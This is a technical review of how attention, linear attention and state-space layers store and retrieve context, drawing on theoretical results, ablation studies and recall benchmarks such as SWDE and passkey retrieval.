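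### The indexing problem

Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, used a simple task to show that more precise numbers do not get around the counting limit, even though a single real number with unlimited digits could encode a whole library. The model receives L bits and a number i, and it must output the i-th bit.

If i comes last, a fixed number of small recurrent, state-space or linear attention layers cannot solve the task once L is large enough, even with infinitely precise arithmetic. One small softmax layer can solve it. "Small" means that the number of parameters grows more slowly than any power of L.

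In the proof, the last token has access to a summary of the past consisting of p real numbers. From these numbers and i, the model computes its answer in t arithmetic steps. Any string of L bits may have come before, so for each of the 2ᴸ possible lists of answers, some setting of the p numbers must produce that list. A theorem from learning theory limits the length of such a list to the order of t²p² for a computation of this size, so the task is impossible when L is larger. Storing the numbers with more digits doesn't help, because a short computation cannot extract the extra information. This partly answers the question about usable bits, since the limit comes from reading the state as well as from storing information in it.

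Softmax attention solves the task by giving position k the key (cos k, sin k) and turning the index i into the query (cos i, sin i). Their dot product is cos(k − i), which is largest when k = i. Multiplying it by a large constant puts nearly all the attention weight on the bit at position i.

Linear attention can also solve it in two layers if every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In the first layer, each position receives i from the end of the text, and its feedforward network outputs zero unless the position is number i. The second layer sums these outputs, which leaves only the bit at position i. This model has no exponential, but it can still process the earlier tokens after the question arrives. The result supports the idea that fixed-state models are limited because they must select what to keep before they have the question, and it is a theoretical counterpart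 to the gains from repeating the prompt.

The ranking changes if i comes first. A recurrent network with a nonlinear update then needs only one layer, because it can hold i in its state until it reaches that position and then store the bit. Softmax attention, linear attention and state-space models all need two layers.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained models of width 16 on strings of 8 to 64 bits. On tasks where the theory provides a small solution, 158 of 160 runs learned the task perfectly. On tasks where it rules out a small solution for long strings, 70 of 75 runs succeeded at 8 bits, 51 at 16, 13 at 32 and none at 64. Sixty-four bits would fit into four half-precision numbers, so raw storage was not the obstacle here either. However, the theorems concern large L, and the researchers caution that a failure to train is not evidence of impossibility.

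### Pairs in a learned hash table

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of the state each key-value pair takes up in associative recall. It analyzes a simplified Mamba layer without gates, forgetting or nonlinearities, which amounts to linear attention after a short convolution. The convolution lines up each key with the value that follows it, and the layer adds their product to the state.

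The most direct version would give each of the V words in the vocabulary its own dimension. Keys would never overlap and recall would be perfect, but the state would need V × V numbers. The trained model instead multiplies each key by a matrix that compresses it to N dimensions, and represents each value in D dimensions. Koren and colleagues call this a linear hash, by analogy with a hash table, which uses each key to compute where to store its entry. In a linear hash, the computed location is a direction in a small space, and the directions for different keys are only nearly perpendicular.

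The small overlaps cause interference. Suppose the state holds F facts and the model asks for one of them. The right answer gets a score of about 1. Each unrelated fact adds a little to the score of a wrong answer, in proportion to the chance overlap between two keys, about 1/√N, times the chance overlap between two values, about 1/√D. These contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so F of them add up to noise of size

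σ ≈ √(F / ND).

The right answer has to beat the highest of V noisy scores, which is typically near σ√(2 ln V). It therefore tends to win when ND is larger than 2F ln V. The full formula for the probability of correct recall is

p ≈ Φ(√(ND/F) − √(2 ln V)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The required memory grows in proportion to the number of facts, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary.

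No fixed-state model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. After the model has read all the facts, we can run it from the resulting state once for each key. The answers reveal every value, so the state must have contained about F·log₂(V/2) bits, less an allowance for errors. This argument holds however the model updates its state.

The constant factor is nevertheless large. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and 98% accuracy, the formula requires ND to be about 43 times F. At 16 bits per number, that is almost 700 bits to store a value that contains 14 bits of information, so the layer uses about 2% of its nominal capacity. At the same efficiency, the 552,960 numbers in the Gated DeltaNet state could hold about 13,000 pairs instead of 630,000. This is a rough extrapolation, since Gated DeltaNet updates its state differently and a language model needs the state for much more than recall.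 But it suggests that a single layer could still hold 4,096 pairs despite the capacity lost to interference.

### How well trained models fit the law

Koren and colleagues first checked that trained models use this mechanism. They projected the state of a trained linear model into vocabulary space and recovered the table of facts from the prompt. Recall failed completely when they removed the convolution. The models had also learned to keep keys and values in separate subspaces, so that accidental pairs, such as a value and the next key, did not add noise. In the single-question task, this separation doubles the number of facts a state of a given size can hold, compared with a simpler set of weights the researchers designed by hand.

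They then trained models with many combinations of N and D. With a vocabulary of 1,024 and 16 facts, accuracy in the linear models closely followed a refined formula that replaces F with aF + N. The constant a comes from the theory and is 1 for a single question and about 5/4 for many. Adding layers had the same effect as enlarging the state. One layer with N = 12, two with N = 6 and three with N = 4 all reached about 38% accuracy.

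The theory fits less closely outside these conditions. A complete Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinearities, follows the same curve only after the researchers halved a from its linear value to fit the data. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 and texts of up to 4,000 tokens, vocabulary size affected recall 1.18 to 1.56 times as strongly as predicted. Each accuracy is the best of several training runs, because the theory describes what a model can store, not how reliably training finds the solution.

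In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall declined as the prompt contained more facts. The largest model did best, but recall did not consistently improve with size among the smaller ones. These results agree only broadly with the theory. The law is well supported for models trained only on recall, but whether it predicts a language model's recall is still an open question.

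Other work also finds that the state has to grow with the number of pairs. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* reports approximately linear growth across several kinds of linear attention. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), gated linear attention needed a larger state for more pairs, while softmax attention averaged at least 99.9% in every setting. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, recurrent designs differed at a model dimension of 32, but at 128 every design solved every version of the task. A comparison of update rules on an easy recall task may therefore find no difference because every model has more capacity than the task needs.

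### Finding one key among many

Koren and colleagues' theory concerns how much a state can store, whereas Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, ask how wide a layer must be to find the right item. In their task, R different keys appear in random order, then all appear again in a new order, and so on. Each key comes with a vector. When a key returns, the model must predict a noisy response that depends on the vector from the key's previous appearance. It must also use all the responses so far to estimate how responses depend on vectors.

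The compressed keys have on the order of log R dimensions. A key's dot product with itself is 1, and with any other key it is below 1/3. Softmax can use this gap to put almost all the weight on one key. With 1,000 keys, if the query is scaled so that the right key scores 20, the others score below 6.7 and the right key gets more than 99.8% of the weight. Normalized linear attention could give it as little as 0.3%.

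Arda and colleagues prove that linear attention with any fixed number of layers keeps making avoidable errors on this task, however wide it is and however many earlier tokens it can access. This is direct theoretical evidence that access to the full sequence is not enough if the model cannot also attend sharply. However, the models in the theorem have no feedforward networks between their attention layers, and such networks could in principle make similar keys easier to tell apart.

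A state-space model can solve the task by using its gates to give each candidate a separate place in the state. This requires a state of at least on the order of R/log R numbers, and on the order of R numbers is enough. Softmax attention needs a width of only about log R, which Arda and colleagues call an exponential advantage in width.

One experiment tested the mechanisms on a simulated game with ten options, in which the model predicts whether the current choice will pay off. The result of each earlier choice arrives late, and only a key links it to that choice. A score of 0 corresponds to ignoring the history and 1 to ideal prediction. With 32 keys, the softmax transformer reached 0.8 in 9 of 35 combinations of width and context length. Without the softmax, the transformer never reached 0.8, even though it kept its feedforward networks.

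Full Mamba-2 reached 0.8 in 8 of 24 configurations. The same eight still did so when the researchers made its decay independent of the input. None did when they also removed the nonlinearity that Mamba-2 applies before writing to its state. Some sharp, nonlinear selection was therefore necessary, but input-dependent decay did not have to provide it.

For each number of keys, the next experiment searched for the smallest width that reached 0.8. The table also gives the total memory at that width, which is the cached keys and values for the transformer and the states of both layers for Mamba-2.

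| Number of keys | Transformer width | Mamba-2 state per layer | Numbers in the transformer's cache | Numbers in Mamba-2's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 16 | 10 | 256 | 10,240 | 512 |
| 32 | 12 | 1,024 | 12,288 | 2,048 |
| 64 | 12 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 8,192 |
| 128 | 24 | none up to 16,384 | 24,576 | none up to 32,768 |

The widths differ as the theory predicts. Mamba-2's state grows faster than the theory requires, quadrupling each time the number of keys doubles. But up to 64 keys, the successful Mamba-2 models stored fewer numbers in total than the transformers did. An attention layer can be narrow because it keeps a separate entry for each of the 256 tokens in the text. The transformers' smaller width therefore doesn't mean they used less memory, though some of them could have worked with a shorter cache.

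Training may partly explain the failure at 128 keys. On a simpler version of the game, Mamba-2 succeeded with 128 keys and 8,192 numbers per layer. The reported scores also come from the best training runs, and both kinds of model had extra help finding the solution during training.

### Position and steady averaging

Recurrent models do well at tracking a changing state, and Arda and colleagues identify two further tasks that suit them. One is averaging, in which a model estimates a fixed quantity from many noisy observations and can weight each observation only by its age. Under this restriction, a simple state-space model uses the optimal weights, which fade gradually with age. The best one-layer linear attention weights everything in a window equally, and its excess error, summed over the text, is at least 15% higher than the state-space model's.

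More complex models can avoid this restriction, but they still tend toward one weighting pattern. A one-layer softmax transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 both learned to average observations. Mamba-2's error was 1.9 times the transformer's when equal weights were ideal, and the transformer's error was 4.3 times Mamba-2's when fading weights were ideal. Initializing the weaker model with parameters that favored the other pattern closed most of the gap, so the difference came mainly from what each architecture learns easily rather than what it can represent.

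In the other task, each response belongs to the vector from a fixed number of steps earlier, so the model doesn't have to search for a key. A state-space model can pair them with a convolution that reaches back far enough, and then needs its state only for the running estimate. Attention needs a second layer for the pairing and a long cache for the estimate. In a version of the game with a delay of 16 steps, Mamba-2 needed a convolution 17 tokens wide instead of the usual four. Even so, among models that reached a score of 0.8, the smallest transformer stored 5.2 times as many numbers as the smallest Mamba-2, counting parameters as well as the cache or state.

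## Retraining models with one part changed

The proofs limit what whole families of models can do, but they don't show which of those limits matter for ordinary text. A more direct test is to change one part of a sequence mixer, retrain the model from scratch, and compare it with the original. Lu, Zhao and colleagues did this for many parts in *How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (NeurIPS 2025). They conclude that a sequence mixer needs "full-sequence arbitrary selection capability", meaning that at every position it must be able to single out any earlier token by comparing that token's key with the current query.

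Lu and colleagues give the selective-access explanation in its most direct form and intend it as a design principle. They acknowledge that Mamba can retrieve some things from context, but its layers have no mechanism for selecting an arbitrary earlier token. They also go further than the recall studies, claiming that models without this mechanism are worse at language modeling in general, not just at special skills such as copying.

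### Training on web pages, testing on papers and code

Lu and colleagues trained eleven designs with about 110 million parameters each. Two were transformers with full softmax attention, one in the older GPT style and one with modern components. A third was the modern transformer with a sliding window of 256 tokens. The others were Mamba-1, Mamba-2, three generations of RWKV, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Based, a mixed design that includes short attention windows and linear attention built on the Taylor series of the exponential. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens in sequences of about 2,000. They also trained 1.3-billion-parameter versions of the modern transformer, its windowed version and the two Mamba models.

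In the first round, Lu and colleagues trained the models on all seven parts of SlimPajama, a public collection of arXiv papers, books, GitHub code, Stack Exchange posts, Wikipedia and two sets of web pages. They then plotted each model's test loss, measured on held-out text from the same mixture, against its training loss. At equal training loss, all the designs had similar test loss.

This agreement is almost automatic. If a model reads each training text only once, its training loss already measures how well it predicts new text, and its loss on held-out text from the same mixture measures nearly the same thing. A poor design would therefore fall on the same line as a good one, but at higher loss.

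In the second round, the models trained only on the two sets of web pages, and the test text came from arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange. This time, models with equal training loss differed on the test text. The two transformers with full attention had the lowest loss, with no significant difference between them. Every fixed-state model did worse, as did Based and the windowed transformer. Lu and colleagues plot these losses without listing the values, so the ranking is easier to determine from their paper than the size of the gaps.

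The models can also differ on some tokens in held-out text from the training distribution. The four fixed-state models that Lindqvist and Orvieto tested had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention on repeated rare word pairs, but within 0.04 nats of it on all other tokens.

That may explain why unfamiliar text reveals a gap even in the average loss. A model trained only on web pages knows little about the variable names in a program or the notation in a physics paper, and has to learn them from the context. The gap may therefore reflect the known recall deficit, on text that requires more recall, rather than a broader weakness. Lu and colleagues report only average losses for the unfamiliar text. Splitting those losses in the same way would show which explanation is right.

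### How large the difference is

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *LLMs on the Line*. They plotted losses on one kind of text against losses on another, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Changing the training data moved the curves substantially, but replacing a Llama-style transformer with Mamba moved them very little. They describe the impact of architecture as limited.

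But their published losses have a gap like the one Lu and colleagues found. The table compares two models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training text | Loss on held-out training text, both models | Unfamiliar text | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.90 | The Pile | 4.02 | 3.89 |
| C4 (web pages) | 3.17 | The Pile | 4.13 | 4.05 |
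| The Pile (mixed text and code) | 2.75 | C4 | 3.70 | 3.71 |

After training on web pages, the transformer leads on the Pile by 0.13 in one case and 0.08 in the other. For a smaller pair of models, with about 370 million parameters, the gaps are 0.17 and 0.10. The difference disappears after training on the mixed collection. A separate group, using other training data, thus found the same pattern as Lu and colleagues did in their two rounds.

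The two papers differ mostly in what they compare the gap with. Training the transformer on FineWeb-Edu instead of the Pile raises its loss on the Pile by 1.14, almost nine times as much as switching from the transformer to Mamba does. Architecture therefore has an effect here, but a much smaller one than data.

The effect doesn't always favor attention. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers to five sets of test questions. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's average loss was 3.88 and the transformer's was 4.04, with most of the difference on school science questions. The questions are short, so a model has little context to search. Attention's advantage on unfamiliar text may therefore be limited to long documents with repeated material, such as papers and code.

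Lu and colleagues also tested transfer in only one direction, from web pages to technical text, and the ranking could depend on that choice. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned small transformers separately for several kinds of text and found that the gains often did not carry over to other kinds. For instance, variants tuned on mathematics performed poorly on natural language.

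### Equal loss and equal training

Comparing models at equal training loss gives a modified model more training text whenever the modification slows learning. If the original model reaches a certain loss after 60 billion tokens and the modified version needs 90 billion, the modified version has trained on 50% more text when the two are compared. The extra training might help it on unfamiliar text.

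Some evidence suggests that this distortion is small. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, models of very different sizes fell on the same curves. A small model needs more text than a large one to reach a given loss, so if the additional text brought a separate benefit, the small models should have done better than the large ones on other text at the same loss, but they didn't. Changing the learning rate and its schedule also left the curves in place. This matters because Lu and colleagues used one learning rate for all designs of a given size, which probably suited some designs better than others.

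Comparing models at equal loss is a sensible way to test how well their skill transfers to new text, but a poor way to choose which one to train, since a design that transfers well but learns slowly may still be worse for a given amount of compute. Shen and colleagues' fixed-state designs generally did better on outside text at equal compute. They may have improved more with that compute but transferred slightly less of the improvement.

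### Parts that affected only the speed of learning

Lu and colleagues ran ablations (experiments that remove or replace a component) on models with about 110 million parameters. They began with Mamba's data-dependent decay, for which the full layer computes many separate rates from the input. One modified version computed a single shared rate, and another had no explicit decay.

Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 both learned more slowly without decay, but at equal training loss, the versions without decay did slightly better than the originals on out-of-distribution text. Lu and colleagues then removed the short convolution from the version without decay. This slowed learning considerably, but again did not harm out-of-distribution performance at equal loss. Removing a normalization step from the full Mamba-2 did no harm either.

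The depth of these Mamba models, which have 24 layers, may explain the convolution result. A single recurrent layer cannot solve associative recall without some way to combine a key with the token before it, but in a deeper model, earlier layers could combine them. The result is consistent with the convolution being a shortcut that the model can learn to do without.

The decay experiment shows that data-dependent decay is not what makes Mamba transfer worse than a transformer, but it can't show how much compression hurts performance, because every version compresses the context into a state of fixed size. Without decay, Mamba-2's update is the same as that of plain linear attention, which still adds every token to that state. If this compression is what holds the model back, removing decay leaves the problem in place. Removing decay also stops old material from fading but lets more of it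 accumulate and interfere, and these two effects may offset each other.

Lu and colleagues also gave the transformer four different treatments of position. Three of them led to very similar out-of-distribution losses and differed only in how fast the models learned: no position encoding, a learned vector for each position, and rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The fourth, ALiBi, did somewhat worse. It subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

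score = qₜ·kᵢ − m(t − i),

where m is a fixed number for each head.

After the exponential, this penalty multiplies each token's unnormalized weight by e⁻ᵐ for every step of distance. This is a forget gate applied to softmax attention, with a constant rate instead of one the model computes from the input.

Lu and colleagues treat position encoding as unimportant, which is fair for the three schemes other than ALiBi. The ALiBi result suggests that recency bias hurts performance. This is consistent with the slight improvement in Mamba without decay, although both effects were small.

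### Parts that changed the loss on unfamiliar text

Three changes to the transformer made it transfer worse at equal training loss. Lu and colleagues call the properties they removed full-sequence visibility, "real relation calculation" (content-based selection) and non-uniform distribution (sharpness).

To test the effect of visibility, they trained transformers with attention windows of various sizes. Learning slowed and loss on unfamiliar text rose gradually as the windows shrank. A 12-layer model with a 256-token window can pass information indirectly across about 3,000 tokens, more than the length of the training sequences, but it still did clearly worse than a model with full attention.

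A smaller window also shrinks the cache, though. A transformer with a 256-token window holds an eighth as much in memory as one with full attention over 2,048 tokens. The experiment therefore supports the visibility explanation and the memory-size explanation about equally. Separating them would require keeping the amount of memory constant while changing which tokens it can contain.

Lu and colleagues tested content-based selection using an idea from Synthesizer, an earlier family of models. One Synthesizer variant replaced the scores between queries and keys with learned constants and performed only slightly worse at language modeling. Lu and colleagues suspected that mixed training data had hidden the harm. They replaced the transformer's keys, or both its keys and queries, with learned constants that are the same for every text, so the weight of an earlier token can't depend on what that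 token is. Both versions did substantially worse on unfamiliar text.

This is good evidence that language models need content-based selection. But fixed-state models such as linear attention, DeltaNet and Mamba-2 also select by content, so it doesn't explain why they perform worse than softmax attention.

The sharpness experiment comes closest to changing one thing alone. Lu and colleagues divided the scores by a temperature τ before applying the exponential:

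wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/τ).

A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores and concentrates the weights. A model could otherwise cancel the temperature by learning longer queries and keys, so Lu and colleagues normalized both. They confirmed the effect by measuring the entropy of the weights, which is highest when all the weights are equal and zero when one token has all the weight.

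If every query and key has length 1, all dot products lie between −1 and 1. At a temperature of 1, no token can then receive more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another, so even a perfect match among 2,000 tokens gets less than 0.4% of the total. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio can reach e²⁰, and a single token can receive nearly all the weight.

Performance on unfamiliar text improved as the temperature fell. All these models kept the full key-value cache and could attend to every token, so neither memory size nor access to tokens can explain the improvement.

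High temperatures bring softmax attention close to linear attention. When qₜ·kᵢ/τ is small, its exponential is approximately 1 + qₜ·kᵢ/τ, a constant plus a dot product. Raising the temperature therefore moves the transformer toward a layer that needs only a fixed-size state, even though its cache is unchanged. The resulting loss in performance shows that keeping the full context brings little benefit when the attention weights are nearly even.

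Some models in this experiment trained on only 25 billion tokens, so part of the comparison reflects an earlier stage of learning. Every model also had a full cache, so the experiment does not show how much sharper reading would help a model with a small memory.

### Attention that reads one token

If selection is what matters, a layer that does nothing but select should work. Lu and colleagues built one and called it Top-1 Element Selection. It compares the query with every earlier key as usual, but its output is simply the value of the best match:

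oₜ = vₘ, where m is the position with the highest score qₜ·kᵢ.

This amounts to softmax attention at a temperature close to zero. Each head reads one token at a time. The version with 1.3 billion parameters has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, so it can still make 384 reads for every token it predicts.

Training such a layer requires a workaround because a small change to a key usually doesn't change which token wins, so the output stays the same and the gradient for that key is zero. Lu and colleagues used the straight-through method, in which the layer outputs only the winning value but the training procedure computes gradients as if the layer had used the ordinary softmax weights. Training can therefore still make the losing tokens better or worse matches.

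At both model sizes, Top-1, which does no averaging over tokens, came close to the full transformer on unfamiliar text at equal training loss, so averaging over many tokens is not essential to attention's advantage. This result would be hard to explain if softmax attention worked mainly by forming a rich summary of the whole text.

Top-1 attention still keeps every key and value, because any of them might be the best match for a later query. Its success therefore can't show whether sharp selection would be enough without a complete cache. Models that select from a bounded memory test this better.

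Top-1 also learns slowly, with what Lu and colleagues call poor convergence. The comparison at equal training loss doesn't reflect this, but a comparison after all models have trained on the same 100 billion tokens does. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, Top-1 then scored 45.1%, compared with 48.4% for the transformer and 51.5% for Mamba-2.

### Attention that reads one chunk

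A more practical version divides the stored keys and values into chunks of 128 tokens. For each query, the layer chooses one complete earlier chunk and applies softmax attention to that chunk and the partial chunk around the current position.

In the exact variant, the layer computes the softmax weights for all earlier keys, adds them up within each chunk, and takes the chunk with the highest total. This means comparing the query with every key. The approximate variant avoids that by replacing exp(x) with 1 + x. The total for a chunk then becomes

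Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ) ≈ Σᵢ (1 + qₜ·kᵢ) = 128(1 + qₜ·k̄),

where k̄ is the average of the chunk's keys. The layer needs only one comparison per chunk.

The shortcut can miss the match that associative recall requires. Suppose one key in a chunk has a score of 10 and the other 127 have scores of 0, while all 128 keys in a second chunk have scores of 0.1. The exact totals of the exponentiated scores are about 22,000 and 141, so the exact variant picks the first chunk. The average scores are 0.08 and 0.10, so the approximate variant picks the second. Training can reduce the problem by giving nearby tokens more similar keys, but the chunk average is still a compressed summary that can hide a single important token.

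Both variants had out-of-distribution losses close to the transformer's and lower than those of the two Mamba models. DeepSeek's NSA and Kimi's MoBA, both published in February 2025, had similar designs to the approximate variant, so the idea was already in use for its speed.

### Recall with equal memory and equal reading

Lu and colleagues then compared the models with 1.3 billion parameters on two groups of tasks. The models had to find particular facts in web pages (SWDE) and US Food and Drug Administration documents (FDA), and answer questions about a paragraph (SQuAD). The final column gives the average score on 13 general tasks, most of them multiple-choice questions with short prompts. All scores are percentages.

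| Model | What one query can read | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | all tokens | 75.1 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Top-1 element | any one token | 68.2 | 27.0 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Top-1 chunk, exact | any one chunk and recent tokens | 69.2 | 22.3 | 44.4 | 50.7 |
| Top-1 chunk, approximate | any one chunk and recent tokens | 61.7 | 27.1 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| Windowed transformer | the last 256 tokens | 13.0 | 1.6 | 41.7 | 49.9 |
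| Mamba-1 | its state | 36.1 | 6.4 | 31.0 | 49.8 |
| Mamba-2 | its state | 38.0 | 17.6 | 35.3 | 50.7 |

The models perform about equally on the general tasks, with averages within 1.5 points of one another. Even the windowed transformer does about as well as the rest, so these tasks hardly test the use of distant context. Some of the tasks are also of little use for comparing models this small. On MMLU, which has four answer choices per question, every model scored between 24% and 26%, about what guessing would give.

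On SWDE, by contrast, Top-1 scored 30 points higher than Mamba-2 while reading a single token per head. The differences on SQuAD are smaller. Lindqvist and Orvieto point out that prompts for SWDE and FDA closely follow the wording of the document, while question-answering prompts are often worded differently from the sentence that contains the answer. An exact match between query and key is more useful on SWDE and FDA.

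A query in a chunk model reads between 129 and 256 tokens, and one in the windowed transformer reads up to 256. The exact chunk model nevertheless scored 69.2% on SWDE, compared with 13.0% for the windowed transformer. Reading more tokens at once can't explain this gap. The chunk model keeps the older text available and can select which parts of it to read.

Another comparison gives a windowed transformer and Mamba-2 the same amount of memory. In each of its 24 layers, the transformer stores a key and a value of 2,048 numbers each for every token in its window, which comes to 25.2 million numbers for a 256-token window. Mamba-2, with its standard settings, has a state of 4,096 × 128 numbers in each of 48 layers, which is also 25.2 million. The transformer uses this memory to keep exact copies of recent tokens, while Mamba-2 keeps a compressed record of the whole context.

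Mamba-2 scored far higher on SWDE and FDA, while the windowed transformer scored higher on SQuAD, where a paragraph usually fits within 256 tokens. So with equal memory, exact copies of recent tokens work better when the fact is close, but a compressed record works better when the fact is so far back that the window no longer holds it.

The full transformer and the Top-1 models avoid this trade-off by using more memory. At 2,048 tokens, their caches hold about 201 million numbers, eight times as many as Mamba-2's state. Their lead over Mamba-2 therefore reflects both sharper selection and a larger, more exact memory, and the recall scores alone can't show how much each contributes.

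### Texts of 100,000 tokens

In their last experiment, Lu and colleagues trained models with about 135 million parameters on sequences of 100,000 tokens. They replaced the sequence mixer in RWKV-7 with full attention, windowed attention or one of the chunk layers, and left the surrounding layers unchanged. The Mamba-2 model kept its own architecture.

On out-of-distribution documents of more than 100,000 tokens, full attention performed best and the exact chunk layer came close. The approximate chunk layer learned much more slowly and transferred less well than full attention, but still outperformed the fixed-state models. Its weakness was more visible here than on short sequences, perhaps because long documents contain many more wrong chunks it could select.

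The models also had to find a passkey, a short code hidden in long, irrelevant text. The table gives the percentage of passkeys they found and their training speed relative to full attention.

| Sequence mixer | Training speed | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.0 | 76.2 | 49.8 | 25.6 | 15.8 |
| Top-1 chunk, exact | 1.9 | 76.8 | 49.8 | 22.0 | 11.8 |
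| Top-1 chunk, approximate | 4.5 | 78.8 | 48.6 | 21.4 | 15.0 |
| Window of 256 tokens | 5.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RWKV-7 | 2.5 | 70.8 | 14.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Reading one chunk instead of the whole text reduced accuracy only slightly, and the approximate layer trained almost as fast as Mamba-2. The speed advantage was smaller in generation. With 50,000 tokens of input, both chunk layers generated text about 1.2 times as fast as full attention, while RWKV-7 was only 0.73 times as fast.

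The windowed model fails as expected, since 12 layers with windows of 256 tokens can't carry information across 16,000 tokens. RWKV-7 was within six points of full attention at 16,000 tokens, so a fixed state can hold a passkey over a considerable distance, but it had lost most of its accuracy at 32,000. Later updates may have gradually erased the passkey, or so much other material may have interfered with reading it. Lack of room for the passkey is an unlikely cause, as it was for the single phone number in the Reversed Phonebook test.

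Full attention has neither problem, because later text can't alter its stored keys and values. Its score still fell from 76% at 16,000 tokens to 16% at 100,000. For models of this size and training, keeping an exact record and being able to select from it did not guarantee retrieving the right entry.

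## Experiments that separate sharp selection from a growing memory

The Top-1 model and the transformers in the temperature experiment all kept a full key-value cache, so they could not show what sharp selection achieves with less memory. Replacing linear attention with softmax attention both makes the memory grow with the text and makes the reading sharp. Treating these as separate factors gives four kinds of layer.

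| | Linear reading | Sharp reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | Plain linear attention | Softmax over a fixed number of memory slots |
| Growing memory | A growing set of linear-attention states | Softmax attention over all tokens |

A fixed-size memory with sharp reads should recall well if sharpness matters most, and a growing set of linear states should do so if memory growth matters most. Researchers have built layers of both kinds, but the two factors are mathematically linked, so the results are harder to interpret than if the factors were independent.

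### When a larger memory changes nothing

In a layer with a separable match, the weight of an earlier token is φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ), where φ turns each vector into a list of m features. An m × d matrix can replace this layer's whole cache without changing any output, so the layer gains nothing by keeping all the tokens. A growing memory can help only if the weights depend on the query and token in a way that no list of m features can express.

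A separable match can be sharp if the list is long enough, but a longer list makes the state larger. The exponential would need an infinite list. A cache stores 2d numbers per token and the state stores md in total, so the state saves memory only on texts longer than about m/2 tokens. Sharpening a separable match therefore usually means enlarging the state, and an experiment that does this changes sharpness and memory size at once. The alternative is to keep the state small and apply a nonlinear function, such as a softmax, to what it contains.

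### Softmax attention as a sum of recurrences

Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, work out what the infinite list looks like. They expand the exponential as a Taylor series:

exp(q·k) = 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2! + (q·k)³/3! + …

Each power of the dot product is separable. For the square, (q·k)² equals the dot product of two longer vectors, one with every product of two entries of q and one with every product of two entries of k. For the n-th power the vectors contain products of n entries and have length dⁿ. Writing these vectors as q⊗ⁿ and k⊗ⁿ, softmax attention becomes

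oₜ = Gₜ Σₙ (1/n!) (Hₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)ᵀ q⊗ⁿ,  with  Hₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾ + kₜ⊗ⁿvₜᵀ,

where Gₜ is 1 divided by the usual softmax denominator. Softmax attention is thus a sum of infinitely many linear recurrences, each with a larger state than the one before. The term for n = 1 is plain linear attention.

The table uses the two tokens with scores of 10 and 8 to show how much each additional power contributes. It lists the first token's share of the weight when the series stops early, and the number of rows in the largest state if d is 64.

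| Highest power kept | Weight of the first token | Rows in the largest state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 0.72 | about a billion |
| 10 | 0.84 | about 10¹⁸ |
| All (softmax) | 0.88 | infinite |

Unlike softmax, a truncated power series limits how sharply attention can focus on one token. With powers up to the tenth, the first token's weight can't exceed 0.90, however large the query vector's norm, because the highest power dominates at large scores and (10/8)¹⁰ is only about 9.3.

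Mongaras and Larson trained Llama-style models with about 300 million parameters, changing only the attention formula. As they added powers, the loss moved smoothly from that of linear attention to that of softmax, and with powers up to ten the difference from softmax was negligible. The ten-power model's state is too large to run as a recurrence, so the experiment tests the formula rather than a practical fixed-state model.

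The result also depends on applying the powers to the raw dot product. Some linear attention designs first pass queries and keys through a function that makes their entries positive. Adding powers improved these designs too, but even with ten powers they performed worse than softmax. Attention based on cosine similarity gained nothing from higher powers. Its scores never exceed 1, so their powers are small and the factorials shrink them further, which has the same effect as a high softmax temperature.

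In another test, Mongaras and Larson removed the softmax denominator and instead divided each output vector by its own length. The loss closely followed that of ordinary softmax, including in a model with about 2 billion parameters and in one with sequences of 4,096 tokens, though they cut some of these larger runs short. This is expected because the denominator is one positive number per query, so removing it changes the length of the output but not its direction or the relative weights of the tokens. Replacing the exponential with a separable function based on ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, changed the relative weights and raised the loss substantially, with or without the length normalization.

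These tests all measure average loss, so a model with ten powers could match softmax on them and still be worse at recalling one fact among thousands of similar ones.

### Squaring the match

The second power gives a state small enough to use. Many of the d² products are duplicates, so a squared match needs d(d + 1)/2 rows, or 2,080 when d is 64. In *2Mamba2Furious*, Mongaras and Larson (2026) built a simplified Mamba-2 with such a state and called it 2Mamba. Its loss came close to that of softmax attention at about 300 and 700 million parameters, on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, while Mamba-2's loss was clearly higher.

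They also tested recall by hiding a password in long, irrelevant text. After a longer training run, 2Mamba retrieved the password slightly more often than the softmax model and much more often than Mamba-2. A fixed state can therefore match attention on a simple retrieval task at this scale.

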